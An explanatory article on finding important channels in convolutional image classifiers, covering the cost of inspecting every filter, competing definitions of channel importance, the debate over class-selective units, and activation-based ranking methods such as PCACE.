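# How to find the important channels in a large convolutional network automatically

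## Why people cannot inspect every filter

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into an answer, usually the name of what the image shows, by passing it through a series of layers. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the rules these layers apply. It adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers on a large set of labelled photographs are mostly right. People then have to find out what the intermediate steps respond to, and the field that tries to do this is called mechanistic interpretability. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), early visualization work on image networks showed simple patterns in the first layers and more complex ones in later layers, and researchers then found individual units that responded to objects and other concepts with everyday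 names. The obvious way to extend this work to a whole network is to go through its units one at a time and write down what each responds to, which is difficult because there are so many.

### Filters, channels and activations

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional maps and puts out another stack. For the first layer the incoming maps are the red, green and blue values of the image. A *filter* is a learned set of weights that produces one output map, and that map is a *channel*, so a layer with 256 filters has 256 output channels. Within a filter there is a separate small grid of weights for each incoming channel. This slice, which connects one input channel to one output channel, is a *kernel*. The filter slides its kernels across the incoming maps, multiplies weights by values and adds everything up into one number per position:

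$$z_k(y,x) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} W_{k,c}(u,v)\,a_c(y+u,\,x+v)$$

Here $a_c$ is incoming channel $c$, $W_{k,c}$ is the kernel that connects it to filter $k$, $u$ and $v$ index the kernel's rows and columns, and $b_k$ is a constant. Many networks then set negative results to zero. A filter with 3×3 kernels over 64 incoming channels has 64 kernels and 576 weights.

Terminology varies between papers. Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021), in *PCACE*, use "unit", "filter", "channel" and "neuron" interchangeably and remark that there seems to be no consensus. Molnar, in his textbook chapter *Feature Visualization*, uses "neuron" only for a single position within a channel. By that definition a network often has millions of neurons, so he recommends studying channels as a more practical option. Channels are also a natural choice because every position in a channel is computed with the same weights.

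Running a set of images through the network and recording one layer produces an *activation tensor*, an array $A[n,c,h,w]$ indexed by image, channel, height and width. For a thousand images and a layer of 256 channels, each 14 positions high and 14 wide, the tensor holds about 50 million numbers. At its end, the network computes one *class score* for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities. Casacuberta and colleagues use the scores rather than the probabilities because the conversion squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1.

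*Ablation* means replacing a channel's activations with zero, or with an average value, to see what changes in the rest of the network. A *circuit* is a subset of channels, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced by hand a circuit in which a car detector uses the outputs of window and wheel detectors.

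### Reading one channel by hand

Olah (2020), in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gave an example of how a person inspects a channel, using channel 409 in layer 4b of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The first step is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the images by how strongly the channel responds, and look at the first dozen or so, called the *top-activating images*. For channel 409, these images suggested a dog-head detector. They could not confirm this, because a channel that responds to snouts, or to a kind of fur that grows only on heads, would rank the same photographs highest.

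The next step is *feature visualization*, which synthesizes an image to make the chosen channel respond strongly. The computer starts from random noise $x$ and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the channel's mean activation $\bar a_k$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \gamma\,\frac{\partial \bar a_k}{\partial x}$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the step. Extra constraints keep the picture from dissolving into high-frequency noise. Whatever appears in the result is there because it raised the response, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely happened to be in the scene. For channel 409 the synthesized image combined snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, which counts against the snout and the fur hypotheses.

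Studying a channel thoroughly takes much longer than looking at its top-activating images. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examines channel 379 of layer 3b, which responds to curves in one orientation. Many of its top-activating images show clocks, so a person who looked only at those might well have recorded a clock detector. Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 images from the whole range of activation without seeing the channel's responses. After hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team also rotated photographs to see when the response faded, and drew artificial curves and angles of varying shape. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's activation, on a measure that weights each response by its size and frequency. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires, which is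 plausible but still an interpretation, even though this channel is one of the easier ones in the network to interpret.

Olah and colleagues list further ways to test an explanation of a channel. One can check whether the incoming weights would produce the supposed response, check whether it makes sense for later channels to use this one, and replace the learned weights with hand-written ones. Test images become harder to make as the channels become more abstract. A short script can draw a curve, but showing dog heads from every side requires a three-dimensional model. Some channels are also *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single phrase describes them. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

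### What it would cost to read them all

The architecture of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, fixes its number of filters. The network consists of a first layer and four stages of repeated blocks, with three convolutional layers in every block. It adds each block's input to its output. At the start of each stage, the two have different numbers of channels, so an extra layer of filters, called the shortcut projection, converts the input to match the output.

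| Part of ResNet-50 | Blocks | Filters in each block | Filters in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | – | – | 64 |
| Stage 1 | 3 | 64 + 64 + 256 | 1,152 |
| Stage 2 | 4 | 128 + 128 + 512 | 3,072 |
| Stage 3 | 6 | 256 + 256 + 1,024 | 9,216 |
| Stage 4 | 3 | 512 + 512 + 2,048 | 9,216 |
| Shortcut projections | – | 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 across the four stages | 3,840 |
| Total | | | 26,560 |

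Suppose that a person spends five minutes on each channel, enough to look at the top-activating images and a feature visualization and write a sentence of notes. Inspecting every channel in one network would then take that person 132,800 minutes, or about 2,200 hours. At 40 hours a week, that is 55 weeks, more than a working year.

InceptionV1 is smaller. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) treats nine "mixed" layers as its primary ones, and in the published architecture these have 256, 480, 512, 512, 512, 528, 832, 832 and 1,024 channels, or 5,488 in total. Inspecting them at the same pace would take about 457 hours. That time would go to looking and thinking rather than making the pictures, since the appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) already provides visualizations for all nine layers online.

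The best evidence that people can inspect a filter in less than five minutes comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), whose training data consisted of human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Paid workers saw the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted, and summarized them in a sentence. Each description took about 30 seconds. At that speed, one person could caption every channel in ResNet-50 in about 220 hours, so a quick look at every channel is possible.

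The captions show that a quick look at a unit is an unreliable way to learn what it detects. Three people described each unit, and the textual similarity of their descriptions averaged between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network, where identical sentences score 1. For one unit, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Different wording accounts for part of the low scores, but these descriptions would lead a researcher to different ideas of what the unit detects. The exercise also did not cover whole networks. For ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, the workers described 3,904 units in each of two trained copies, about 5% of the architecture's roughly 75,700 filters.

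Inspecting every connection would take far longer than inspecting every channel. In the third stage of ResNet-50, some layers take 1,024 channels to 256 with 1×1 kernels, so each has 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 kernels. At one second per kernel, a single such layer would take 73 hours. All the convolutional layers together have about 13.4 million kernels, which at one second each would take longer than inspecting all the filters at five minutes each. A second would rarely be enough because, as Olah stressed, a weight means little to a person who does not yet know what the channels at its two ends respond to. If both channels are polysemantic with five meanings each, one kernel stands for 25 possible relations.

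### The attempt on InceptionV1

In 2020 the online journal Distill opened a series of articles called the Circuits thread, with a team at OpenAI as its main contributors. The plan was to go through InceptionV1 by hand, channel by channel, as a collective effort. According to the thread, the network has around 10,000 neurons, which is more than the nine mixed layers contain. Those layers, the three before them and the narrow layers inside them have about 7,300 convolutional filters in total. The remaining neurons are presumably in the network's output and side branches.

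The project's most complete product is a catalogue of the first five layers, which have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 channels, or 1,056 in all. Olah and his co-workers sorted these into families by looking at feature visualizations, top-activating images and the weights to neighbouring layers. The first layer consists mostly of edge filters and colour-contrast detectors. Detectors for lines and very small curves appear by the third layer, and by the fifth there are boundary detectors that combine several cues, along with crude detectors for small heads. The families save labour because often a dozen channels respond to one feature in different orientations or colours, and understanding one makes the others easier to understand. But while some channels became the subject of whole articles, many got only a few minutes of attention, and the team regarded some of its families as just convenient groupings.

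The group began with the early layers because they are the easiest. They lie close to the input, their circuits are only a few layers deep, and they have comparatively few channels. The fifth layer was already harder to catalogue, because many of its channels fit no simple low-level description and do not yet respond to any particular object. Later layers have more channels, more abstract responses and more polysemantic channels, which Olah and colleagues called a major challenge for the whole programme. Most of the later articles in the thread studied particular families, such as curve detectors, in more depth or presented methods for displaying weights, rather than extending the catalogue layer by layer.

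Olah reported in 2020 that, of roughly 10,000 neurons, the team understood about 3,000 "quite well", including around 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the five catalogued layers, the team understood about a quarter of the rest. By the team's own account, studying individual neurons had taken thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours for 3,000 channels would be 40 minutes each. That figure is rough, since some of the time went into channels that stayed obscure, but it makes five minutes per channel look low. The work was useful, because the team could rebuild the curve detectors with hand-written weights, but it is hard to see who would repeat it for each new network. Hohman and colleagues observed in 2019 that modern networks commonly have hundreds of thousands of neurons.

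### Why a random sample does not help

Sampling can answer some questions about a large network. A researcher who wants to know what share of its channels are polysemantic can study 400 chosen at random and estimate the share to within about five percentage points. Sampling is less useful for finding the channels that produce a particular behaviour, because there may be very few of them and a random sample could easily miss them.

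In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested how few channels matter to a single class by removing channels from a 512-channel layer of a scene classifier. When they removed the four most important channels for the class "ski resort", the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

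Suppose a person studied 50 of those 512 channels, chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the four decisive ones is about 66%, and the chance that it includes all four is about 1 in 12,000. Even if the person studied half the layer, the chance of including all four would be only 6%. The person also couldn't tell from the sample that decisive channels were missing, since the channels in it would look as interpretable as any others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that ablating the ten most informative channels for a class reduced accuracy on that class by more than 40%, while ablating a random set made a negligible difference. When Olah's team removed a single channel from InceptionV1, a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

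### Selecting channels or describing them all

One response is to compute a score for every channel and show people only the highest-scoring ones. Casacuberta and colleagues argue that since nobody can apply and analyse feature visualization for thousands of channels, researchers should rank the channels first and use the slow methods only on the top few. Hohman and colleagues likewise extract the channels that respond most strongly across a class of images, and then the most influential connections between them.

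The other response is to have a machine describe every channel, as the system trained on those 20,000 human captions does, but people must still check the descriptions. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people judge every image in the dataset to test one neuron's description would cost about $600, or some $16 million for all of ResNet-50. By choosing the most informative images and combining the judgements better, they cut this to about $4 per description, or roughly $106,000 for the network, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. However, a correct description of what a channel responds to doesn't show whether the network's output depends on that channel. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that how selectively a unit responds is a poor predictor of its importance for the task, so even with accurate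 captions for every channel, researchers would still need to rank the channels by importance.

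## Deciding what counts as an important channel

A program needs a number for each channel to rank them, and "important" could refer to several different numbers. For example, if a channel in a scene classifier responds to beds, a researcher might call it important because it responds strongly to photographs of bedrooms, because its response rises and falls with the score for "bedroom", because the network makes mistakes without it, because no other channel detects beds, or because a person can see at once what it responds to. Channels often have some of these properties without the others, and the right one to measure depends on what the list of channels is for.

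### Five meanings of importance

| Question about the channel | Typical measurement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Does it respond strongly? | Mean or maximum activation on chosen images | Finding candidates cheaply |
| Does its response predict the output? | Correlation between activation and a class score | Explaining a class |
| Does the output depend on it? | Change in scores or accuracy after ablation | Debugging an error, or checking an explanation |
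| Could other channels replace it? | How well the rest of the layer reconstructs its activations | Shrinking a network |
| Can a person understand it? | Match with labelled concepts, or human descriptions | Choosing what to show people |

Response strength is the easiest property to measure, but a strong response doesn't mean that a channel is important. Some channels respond strongly to nearly every image, and the next layer may give a strongly responding channel tiny weights. Correlation with a class score rules out channels that respond to everything, but not channels that later layers don't use. For example, a snow detector would correlate with the score for "ski resort" even if no later layer used it.

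Ablation directly tests whether the network depends on a channel, but it can miss channels that have near-copies. Removing either of two near-copies may change nothing, even though removing both ruins the result, so a list built by removing channels one at a time would leave out both. A score that works well for *pruning*, which means deleting channels to make a network smaller and faster, can therefore work badly for explanation. An engineer pruning the network should delete one of the two channels, but someone explaining how it recognizes bedrooms should see the pair, because it carries the evidence for the answer.

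Debugging requires a narrower definition of importance. If a network has labelled a photograph of a ski resort as a mountain, the useful channels are those whose removal changes the scores for that photograph. Averaging over a whole dataset could hide them.

Whether a person can understand a channel depends partly on the person, but one can also select channels by another criterion and interpret them afterwards. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does this for a convolutional network trained on DNA data. The method identified 112 of 352 units as carrying predictive concepts, few enough to inspect one by one. The researchers then compared the pattern each unit had learned with a database of known binding sites for proteins that regulate genes. First-layer units matched proteins with known roles in the relevant cell types, although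 the training data contained no information about binding sites.

Many existing importance scores come from pruning research. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) breaks them down into interchangeable parts. To build a score, a researcher starts with a channel's weights or its outputs, takes each value, its gradient (how fast the network's error changes with it), or the product of the two, then adds up the results and rescales them. Researchers can generate many scores this way without deciding what a score should measure.

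The simplest of these scores is the size of the weights. It assumes that smaller weights contribute less to the network (*Composition of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning with a Myopic Oracle*, 2020). Chen, Yin and colleagues tested this assumption on single weights rather than whole channels in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026). At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% whose removal changed accuracy most, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Weight size did better for whole channels in two of the studies below.

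### The dispute over class-selective channels

Many networks contain channels that respond mainly to one class, and these look like obvious candidates for a short list. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether they matter more than other channels. They gave each channel a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

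Here $\mu_{max}$ is the channel's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one class. A mean activation of 3 for one class and 1 for the rest gives an index of 0.5.

The team then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss, the error that training tries to minimize, rose on test images. They did this in a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). If selective units mattered most, ranking units by selectivity would give a similar order to ranking them by the rise in loss. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings,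 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. Most of the negative correlation for CIFAR-10 came from early layers, and later layers showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing images that activate them, may be misleading. This conclusion cast doubt on much of the work that uses feature visualization. They noted that the index gives a low value to a channel with a little information about many classes, although a second measure without this flaw led to similar results. They also noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features such as textures or parts of objects.

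Bolei Zhou and three co-workers replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on 365 kinds of scene. When they removed one channel that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely changed because it averages over all 365 classes, and only a few had large losses. More than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, when removed one at a time, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

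The worst result among 365 classes, each with 200 test images, will look bad partly by chance. As a control, Zhou's team randomly rotated the layer's activations, which turns channels into arbitrary mixtures of channels, and removed the mixtures one at a time. The damage to the worst-hit class was smaller than when they removed real channels, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

The two studies are compatible. In Zhou's experiments as well, removing a more selective channel hurt overall accuracy less but hurt the worst-hit class more. The sum of a filter's absolute weights correlated with both kinds of damage. A simple classifier, given a channel's selectivity for every class, correctly predicted which class its removal would hurt most in 38% of cases on networks outside the classifier's training set. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a similar effect for sound, where switching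 off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than switching off random neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to the method that both sides had used. If several channels share a critical property, removing any one of them has little effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the property is unimportant. They noted that in earlier work by Amjad and colleagues, selectivity looked unhelpful when channels were removed singly but beneficial when they were removed in groups. Ablation also cannot reveal whether a network needed to learn selective channels in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself by adding a term to the loss:

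$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean selectivity of the network's channels. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

With a moderate penalty on selectivity, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, rose from 51.57% to 53.60% on Tiny ImageNet, while its mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. Much stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest strength tested, and at the largest reported strength accuracy fell to about 25%. The researchers also checked that the penalized networks had not merely moved the selectivity into mixtures of channels. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand how a network functions.

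That conclusion goes further than the experiment. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can learn to work with channels that are less selective. A network trained in the usual way may still depend on its selective channels, even though it could have learned to rely on less selective ones.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that the importance of class-selective channels in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet depended on the layer. In the first three of the network's four stages, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data and then fell. Removing selective channels from these stages did less harm than removing random ones. In the last stage, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, removing selective channels did more harm than removing random ones. When explaining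 a class, selectivity is therefore a more defensible guide near the output than in earlier layers.

### Measuring relevance and replaceability separately

Single-channel ablation could not account for redundancy. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured redundancy alongside relevance. They argue that a single importance score mixes up how much information a channel carries about the task, which they call the target axis, with whether other channels in the same layer could replace it, which they call the local axis.

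The local axis has two parts. *Input capture* measures how much of the variation in its input a filter passes on:

$$s_i=w_i^{\top}\Sigma_X w_i,\qquad I_X(i)=\tfrac12\log\frac{\sigma_0^2+s_i}{\sigma_0^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the filter's weights as one long list, and $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of the incoming image patches, which records how much each input value varies and how the values vary together. $s_i$ is the variance of the filter's output. The researchers set $\sigma_0^2$ to the median of $s_i$ in the layer, so a channel with median variance scores $\tfrac12\log 2$, or about 0.35. A filter scores higher if its weights are large, or if they line up with the directions in which the input varies most.

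*Peer overlap* measures how much a channel shares with the other $N-1$ channels in its layer:

$$\bar R_X(i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left[-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{ij}^2)\right]$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between channels $i$ and $j$. Each term is zero for unrelated channels and grows without limit as two channels approach exact copies. High input capture with low peer overlap should mark a channel that is hard to replace.

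Because the formula averages over all peers, it can miss a single near-duplicate of a channel. In a layer of 256 channels, one peer with a correlation of 0.99 adds only about 0.008 to the average, whereas a correlation of 0.3 with every peer gives an average of about 0.047. For the removal tests, Safaai and colleagues therefore also measured how well a small group of peers could reconstruct a channel.

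On the target axis, *task information* is

$$I(T;Y_i)=-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{T,i}^2)$$

where $Y_i$ is the channel's activation averaged over positions, $T$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and $\rho_{T,i}$ is the correlation between the two. The quantity is high when the channel's response goes along with the network's margin of success, in either direction. If activations followed a bell-shaped distribution, the formula would give the exact mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Safaai and colleagues use their information measures as approximations.

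They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 (a plain stack of layers) and MobileNetV2 (a compact design) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained each from five random starting points, which made 15 networks. They computed the scores on 5,000 training images and compared channels within each layer. Over 425 combinations of layer and training run, the mean rank correlation between input capture and task information was 0.012. How much input variation a channel passes on therefore hardly predicts its task information. The correlation stayed below 0.1 when they replaced $T$ with five alternatives, such as the score of the correct class alone.

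The two scores are not unrelated by construction. Before training, their correlation was 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. After about ten passes through the data it had fallen to 0.39 and 0.05, and at the end of training it stood at 0.22 and 0.02, so in these runs ResNet-18 kept some of the link. A simplified linear model accounts for how training could cause the split. In this model, the changes to a filter that raise each score fastest point in these directions:

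$$\nabla I_X \propto \Sigma_X w_i,\qquad \nabla I(T;Y_i)\propto c-\frac{w_i^{\top}c}{\sigma_0^2+s_i}\,\Sigma_X w_i$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the inputs and $T$. To raise input capture, a filter has to follow the strongest variation in its input. To raise task information, it has to follow the task, minus a multiple of that same strong variation. If the task depends on subtler variation, the two directions are almost perpendicular, as the researchers found in ResNet-18 throughout training.

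In one ResNet-18 layer with 256 channels, switching from a single score to a score that used both axes changed about 26% of the channels selected as the top half. Two random halves would differ by about 50%, so the choice of score mattered considerably here, though this is one layer of one network.

### Removing channels and replacing them with their peers

To test the local axis, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 sampled channels one at a time, without retraining, and recorded the rise in loss. They then replaced each missing channel with a linear reconstruction fitted from eight other channels in its layer. Among channels whose removal did more than negligible damage, the reconstruction helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage. Much of what these channels supplied was therefore available elsewhere in the layer, but the network could not use it without the added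 reconstruction.

Reconstruction quality predicted how much damage the substitute would undo, with a rank correlation of 0.423, compared with 0.225 for task information. Among channels with similar task information, reconstruction quality still had a correlation of 0.218 with the amount of damage undone, while input capture had almost none. A better reconstruction would be expected to undo more damage, so predicting the damage from plain removal is a harder test of the local scores. They predicted it only weakly. In a larger set of removals, input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8% of the variance in damage, compared with 2.5% for weight size alone.

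The researchers also pruned whole networks, deleting from 10% to 95% of the channels and then retraining briefly. The table gives the accuracy each kind of ranking preserved, averaged over the amount of computation saved, so higher is better. The local scores use input capture, peer overlap or both.

| Ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
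| Best target score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

The best local score beat the best target score in all three networks and in 11 other combinations of network and dataset. This supports the claim that replaceability is a better guide to pruning than relevance. But in VGG-16, weight magnitude and random deletion both did better than either score. Random deletion also beat weight magnitude by a wide margin in ResNet-18. Results like these probably depend on how a method spreads its deletions across layers, as well as how it ranks channels within each layer.

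Input capture has a further weakness in networks with batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel to a standard range. Doubling a filter's weights in such a network does not change what the network computes, because batch normalization cancels the change. When Safaai and colleagues rescaled filters, predictions stayed practically the same, but the ranking by raw output variance, on which input capture depends, changed drastically. Peer overlap and task information use correlations, which rescaling does not affect.

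Task information is also uncertain, because a second estimate without the bell-shaped assumption ranked the channels almost independently of the first, with mean correlations between 0.015 and 0.103. The score is therefore unreliable for deciding which of two channels is more relevant. Errors in a score also push its correlation with any other score towards zero, which may explain part of the low correlation of 0.012. They probably don't explain all of it, since the same formula gave correlations above 0.7 before training. The correlation was 0.154 in ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network, so the separation may be weaker in newer designs.

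For the dispute over selective channels, the two-axis study offers an explanation of why a channel can carry information about the answer and still be safe to remove. Zhou's team got results consistent with this explanation when they trained a version of AlexNet with a random half of one layer's channels turned off at each training step. Class information spread across the layer, and removing any single channel did far less damage to the worst-hit class.

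Safaai and colleagues did not measure class selectivity, however, and they averaged relevance and damage over all 100 classes. A bed detector could therefore look irrelevant and removable, as it would in the experiment by Morcos and colleagues. To explain how a network recognizes bedrooms, one would have to compute relevance and damage for bedrooms alone, and count a channel as important even when other channels could replace it.

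## Ranking channels from recorded activations

The importance scores that require the least computation come from running images through a network and recording how each channel responds. They require no retraining, no ablation and usually no gradients. The researcher chooses a *concept dataset*, a set of example images that define the class or concept of interest, and records each layer's activation tensor. *Pooling* then turns the map that a channel produces for one image into a single number, and a statistic such as the mean combines the channel's numbers across all the images into a score for ranking.

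### Pooling maps and comparing images

The way each activation map is pooled into a single number affects the ranking. A 14×14 map with one value of 50 and zeros elsewhere has a maximum of 50 and a mean of 0.26, while a map with a 1 at every position has a maximum and a mean of 1. The maximum therefore favours channels that respond strongly in one place, such as a detector for a small object, while the mean favours channels that respond weakly across the image. Hohman and colleagues use the maximum because they want to know how strongly a concept is present anywhere in the image, and a mean would dampen that signal.

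In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2026) compared four pooling functions for an interactive tool that displays activations: the maximum, the mean, the square root of the sum of squares, and the sum of all values above an automatically chosen threshold. All except the maximum gave equivalent results for which images a layer represents similarly. The thresholded sum produced the most channels with a consistent response to every image of a class, so they made it the default.

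They also pool absolute values before the network sets negative results to zero. About 19% of the channels in InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1, contained negative values at that point, and adding those to positive ones could cancel a strong response. However, later layers never receive the negative values, so a channel can get a high number for a response that has no effect on the rest of the network.

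To see how the choice of statistic matters, suppose that four images of one class have class scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that three channels give these pooled responses:

| Channel | Responses | Mean | Maximum | Correlation with class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | undefined |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 5 | 20 | 0.77 |

The mean ranks A first, the maximum ranks C first, and correlation ranks B first. The correlation here is the ordinary one,

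$$r=\frac{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)(y_n-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (y_n-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $a_n$ is the channel's response to image $n$, $y_n$ is the class score, and the bars denote means. For channel C, the top of the fraction is 30 and the bottom is $\sqrt{300}\times\sqrt{5}$, or about 38.7. For channel A, which never varies, the formula divides zero by zero.

Channel A could be useless, giving 10 for every image, or it could be a perfect detector for the class. Four images of one class cannot distinguish these possibilities, but adding images of other things can. Suppose four such images all have a class score of 0, and B and C give 0 for each of them. If A also gives 0 for them, its correlation over the eight images is 0.85, ahead of C at 0.70. If A still gives 10, its correlation remains undefined. A correlation within one class measures what makes the network more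 or less confident about members of that class, while a correlation across classes also measures what distinguishes the class from others.

### Correlating a whole map with the class score

Casacuberta and colleagues object to pooling by the mean or maximum because it discards the range of values in a map. Their method, PCACE, correlates the whole map with the class score. The name combines principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data, with alternating conditional expectation (ACE), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman published in 1985. PCACE scores one channel at a time:

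1. Run $n$ images through the network and write the channel's map for each image as one column of a matrix $M$. The matrix then has a row for every map position and a column for every image. Put the $n$ class scores in a separate list.
2. Use PCA to replace the rows with a smaller number of weighted combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. The number of columns stays the same. This saves computing time and avoids a division by zero that can stop ACE when some rows hardly vary.
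3. Use ACE to find the strongest correlation between the combinations and the class score, allowing for curved relationships.
4. Take the absolute value of the result, which lies between 0 and 1, and sort the channels by it.

Ordinary regression would look for a weighted sum of the rows that predicts the class score. ACE may also bend each quantity before adding them up. If image $m$ has class score $y_m$ and values $x_{m,1},\dots,x_{m,p}$ for the combinations from step 2, ACE looks for functions $\theta$ and $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p$ that minimize the average squared gap

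$$\varepsilon^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\bigl(\theta(y_m)-\phi_1(x_{m,1})-\dots-\phi_p(x_{m,p})\bigr)^2$$

while keeping the variance of the transformed scores $\theta(y_m)$ at 1, since otherwise setting everything to zero would be a perfect solution. The algorithm alternates between the two sides. It holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts each $\phi_i$ to explain what the other functions leave over, then holds the $\phi_i$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$, and repeats until the error stops falling. At the best solution, the correlation between the two sides is $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$.

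The extra freedom matters when a channel's response doesn't simply rise or fall with the score. If five images have scores of 1 to 5 and a channel gives 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, the ordinary correlation is 0. ACE can replace each score with its squared distance from 3, which matches the responses exactly and gives a correlation of 1. A high PCACE value therefore shows that the channel's response and the class score are related, but not whether a stronger response goes with a higher score. A method this flexible can also find strong relationships by chance if there are few images.

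Casacuberta and colleagues first tried PCACE on the first convolutional layer of a small network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each map had 26×26 positions, which gave the matrix 676 rows, and they used 500 training images for each digit. Many of the top-ranked channels responded to the edges and surroundings of a digit rather than to its overall shape. The researchers called these "reverse channels" and found that their weights were negative on average.

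They then synthesized an ideal image of each digit using the feature visualization method, but with a class score as the target instead of a channel. The reverse channels hardly responded to these images. Anyone studying only these images would therefore have missed the channels whose responses best predicted the score on real digits.

For ImageNet, they ranked the channels separately within each convolutional layer of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, using 300 images for each of several classes and halving the matrix with PCA. Showing only the top five channels in each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers reduces the number of feature visualizations from 4,224, one per channel, to 65.

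Most of the top channels again responded to something other than the class object. In the first layer of ResNet-18, the second-ranked channel for "Egyptian cat" was channel 6, which responded to whatever was next to the cat. Channel 24, which consistently responded to the cat, came last. Casacuberta and colleagues take this as a sign that channels encode more than the class object. A simpler possible explanation is that all the images showed Egyptian cats, so a channel that responded about equally to every cat would look like channel A in the example above. The ranking would put it last even if the network used it to tell cats from dogs.

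The method also treats every map position as a separate quantity. That suits MNIST, where the digits are centred and a given position usually shows a similar part of the digit. In photographs, a cat detector's response at a fixed position depends partly on where the cat is in the image. Pooling over positions would remove that dependence.

Casacuberta and colleagues found no relevant correlation between the channel rankings for different ImageNet classes, and conclude that a global ranking can't be derived from single-class rankings. But noisy scores would also produce uncorrelated rankings. Ranking the channels again with a different set of 300 images from the same class would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

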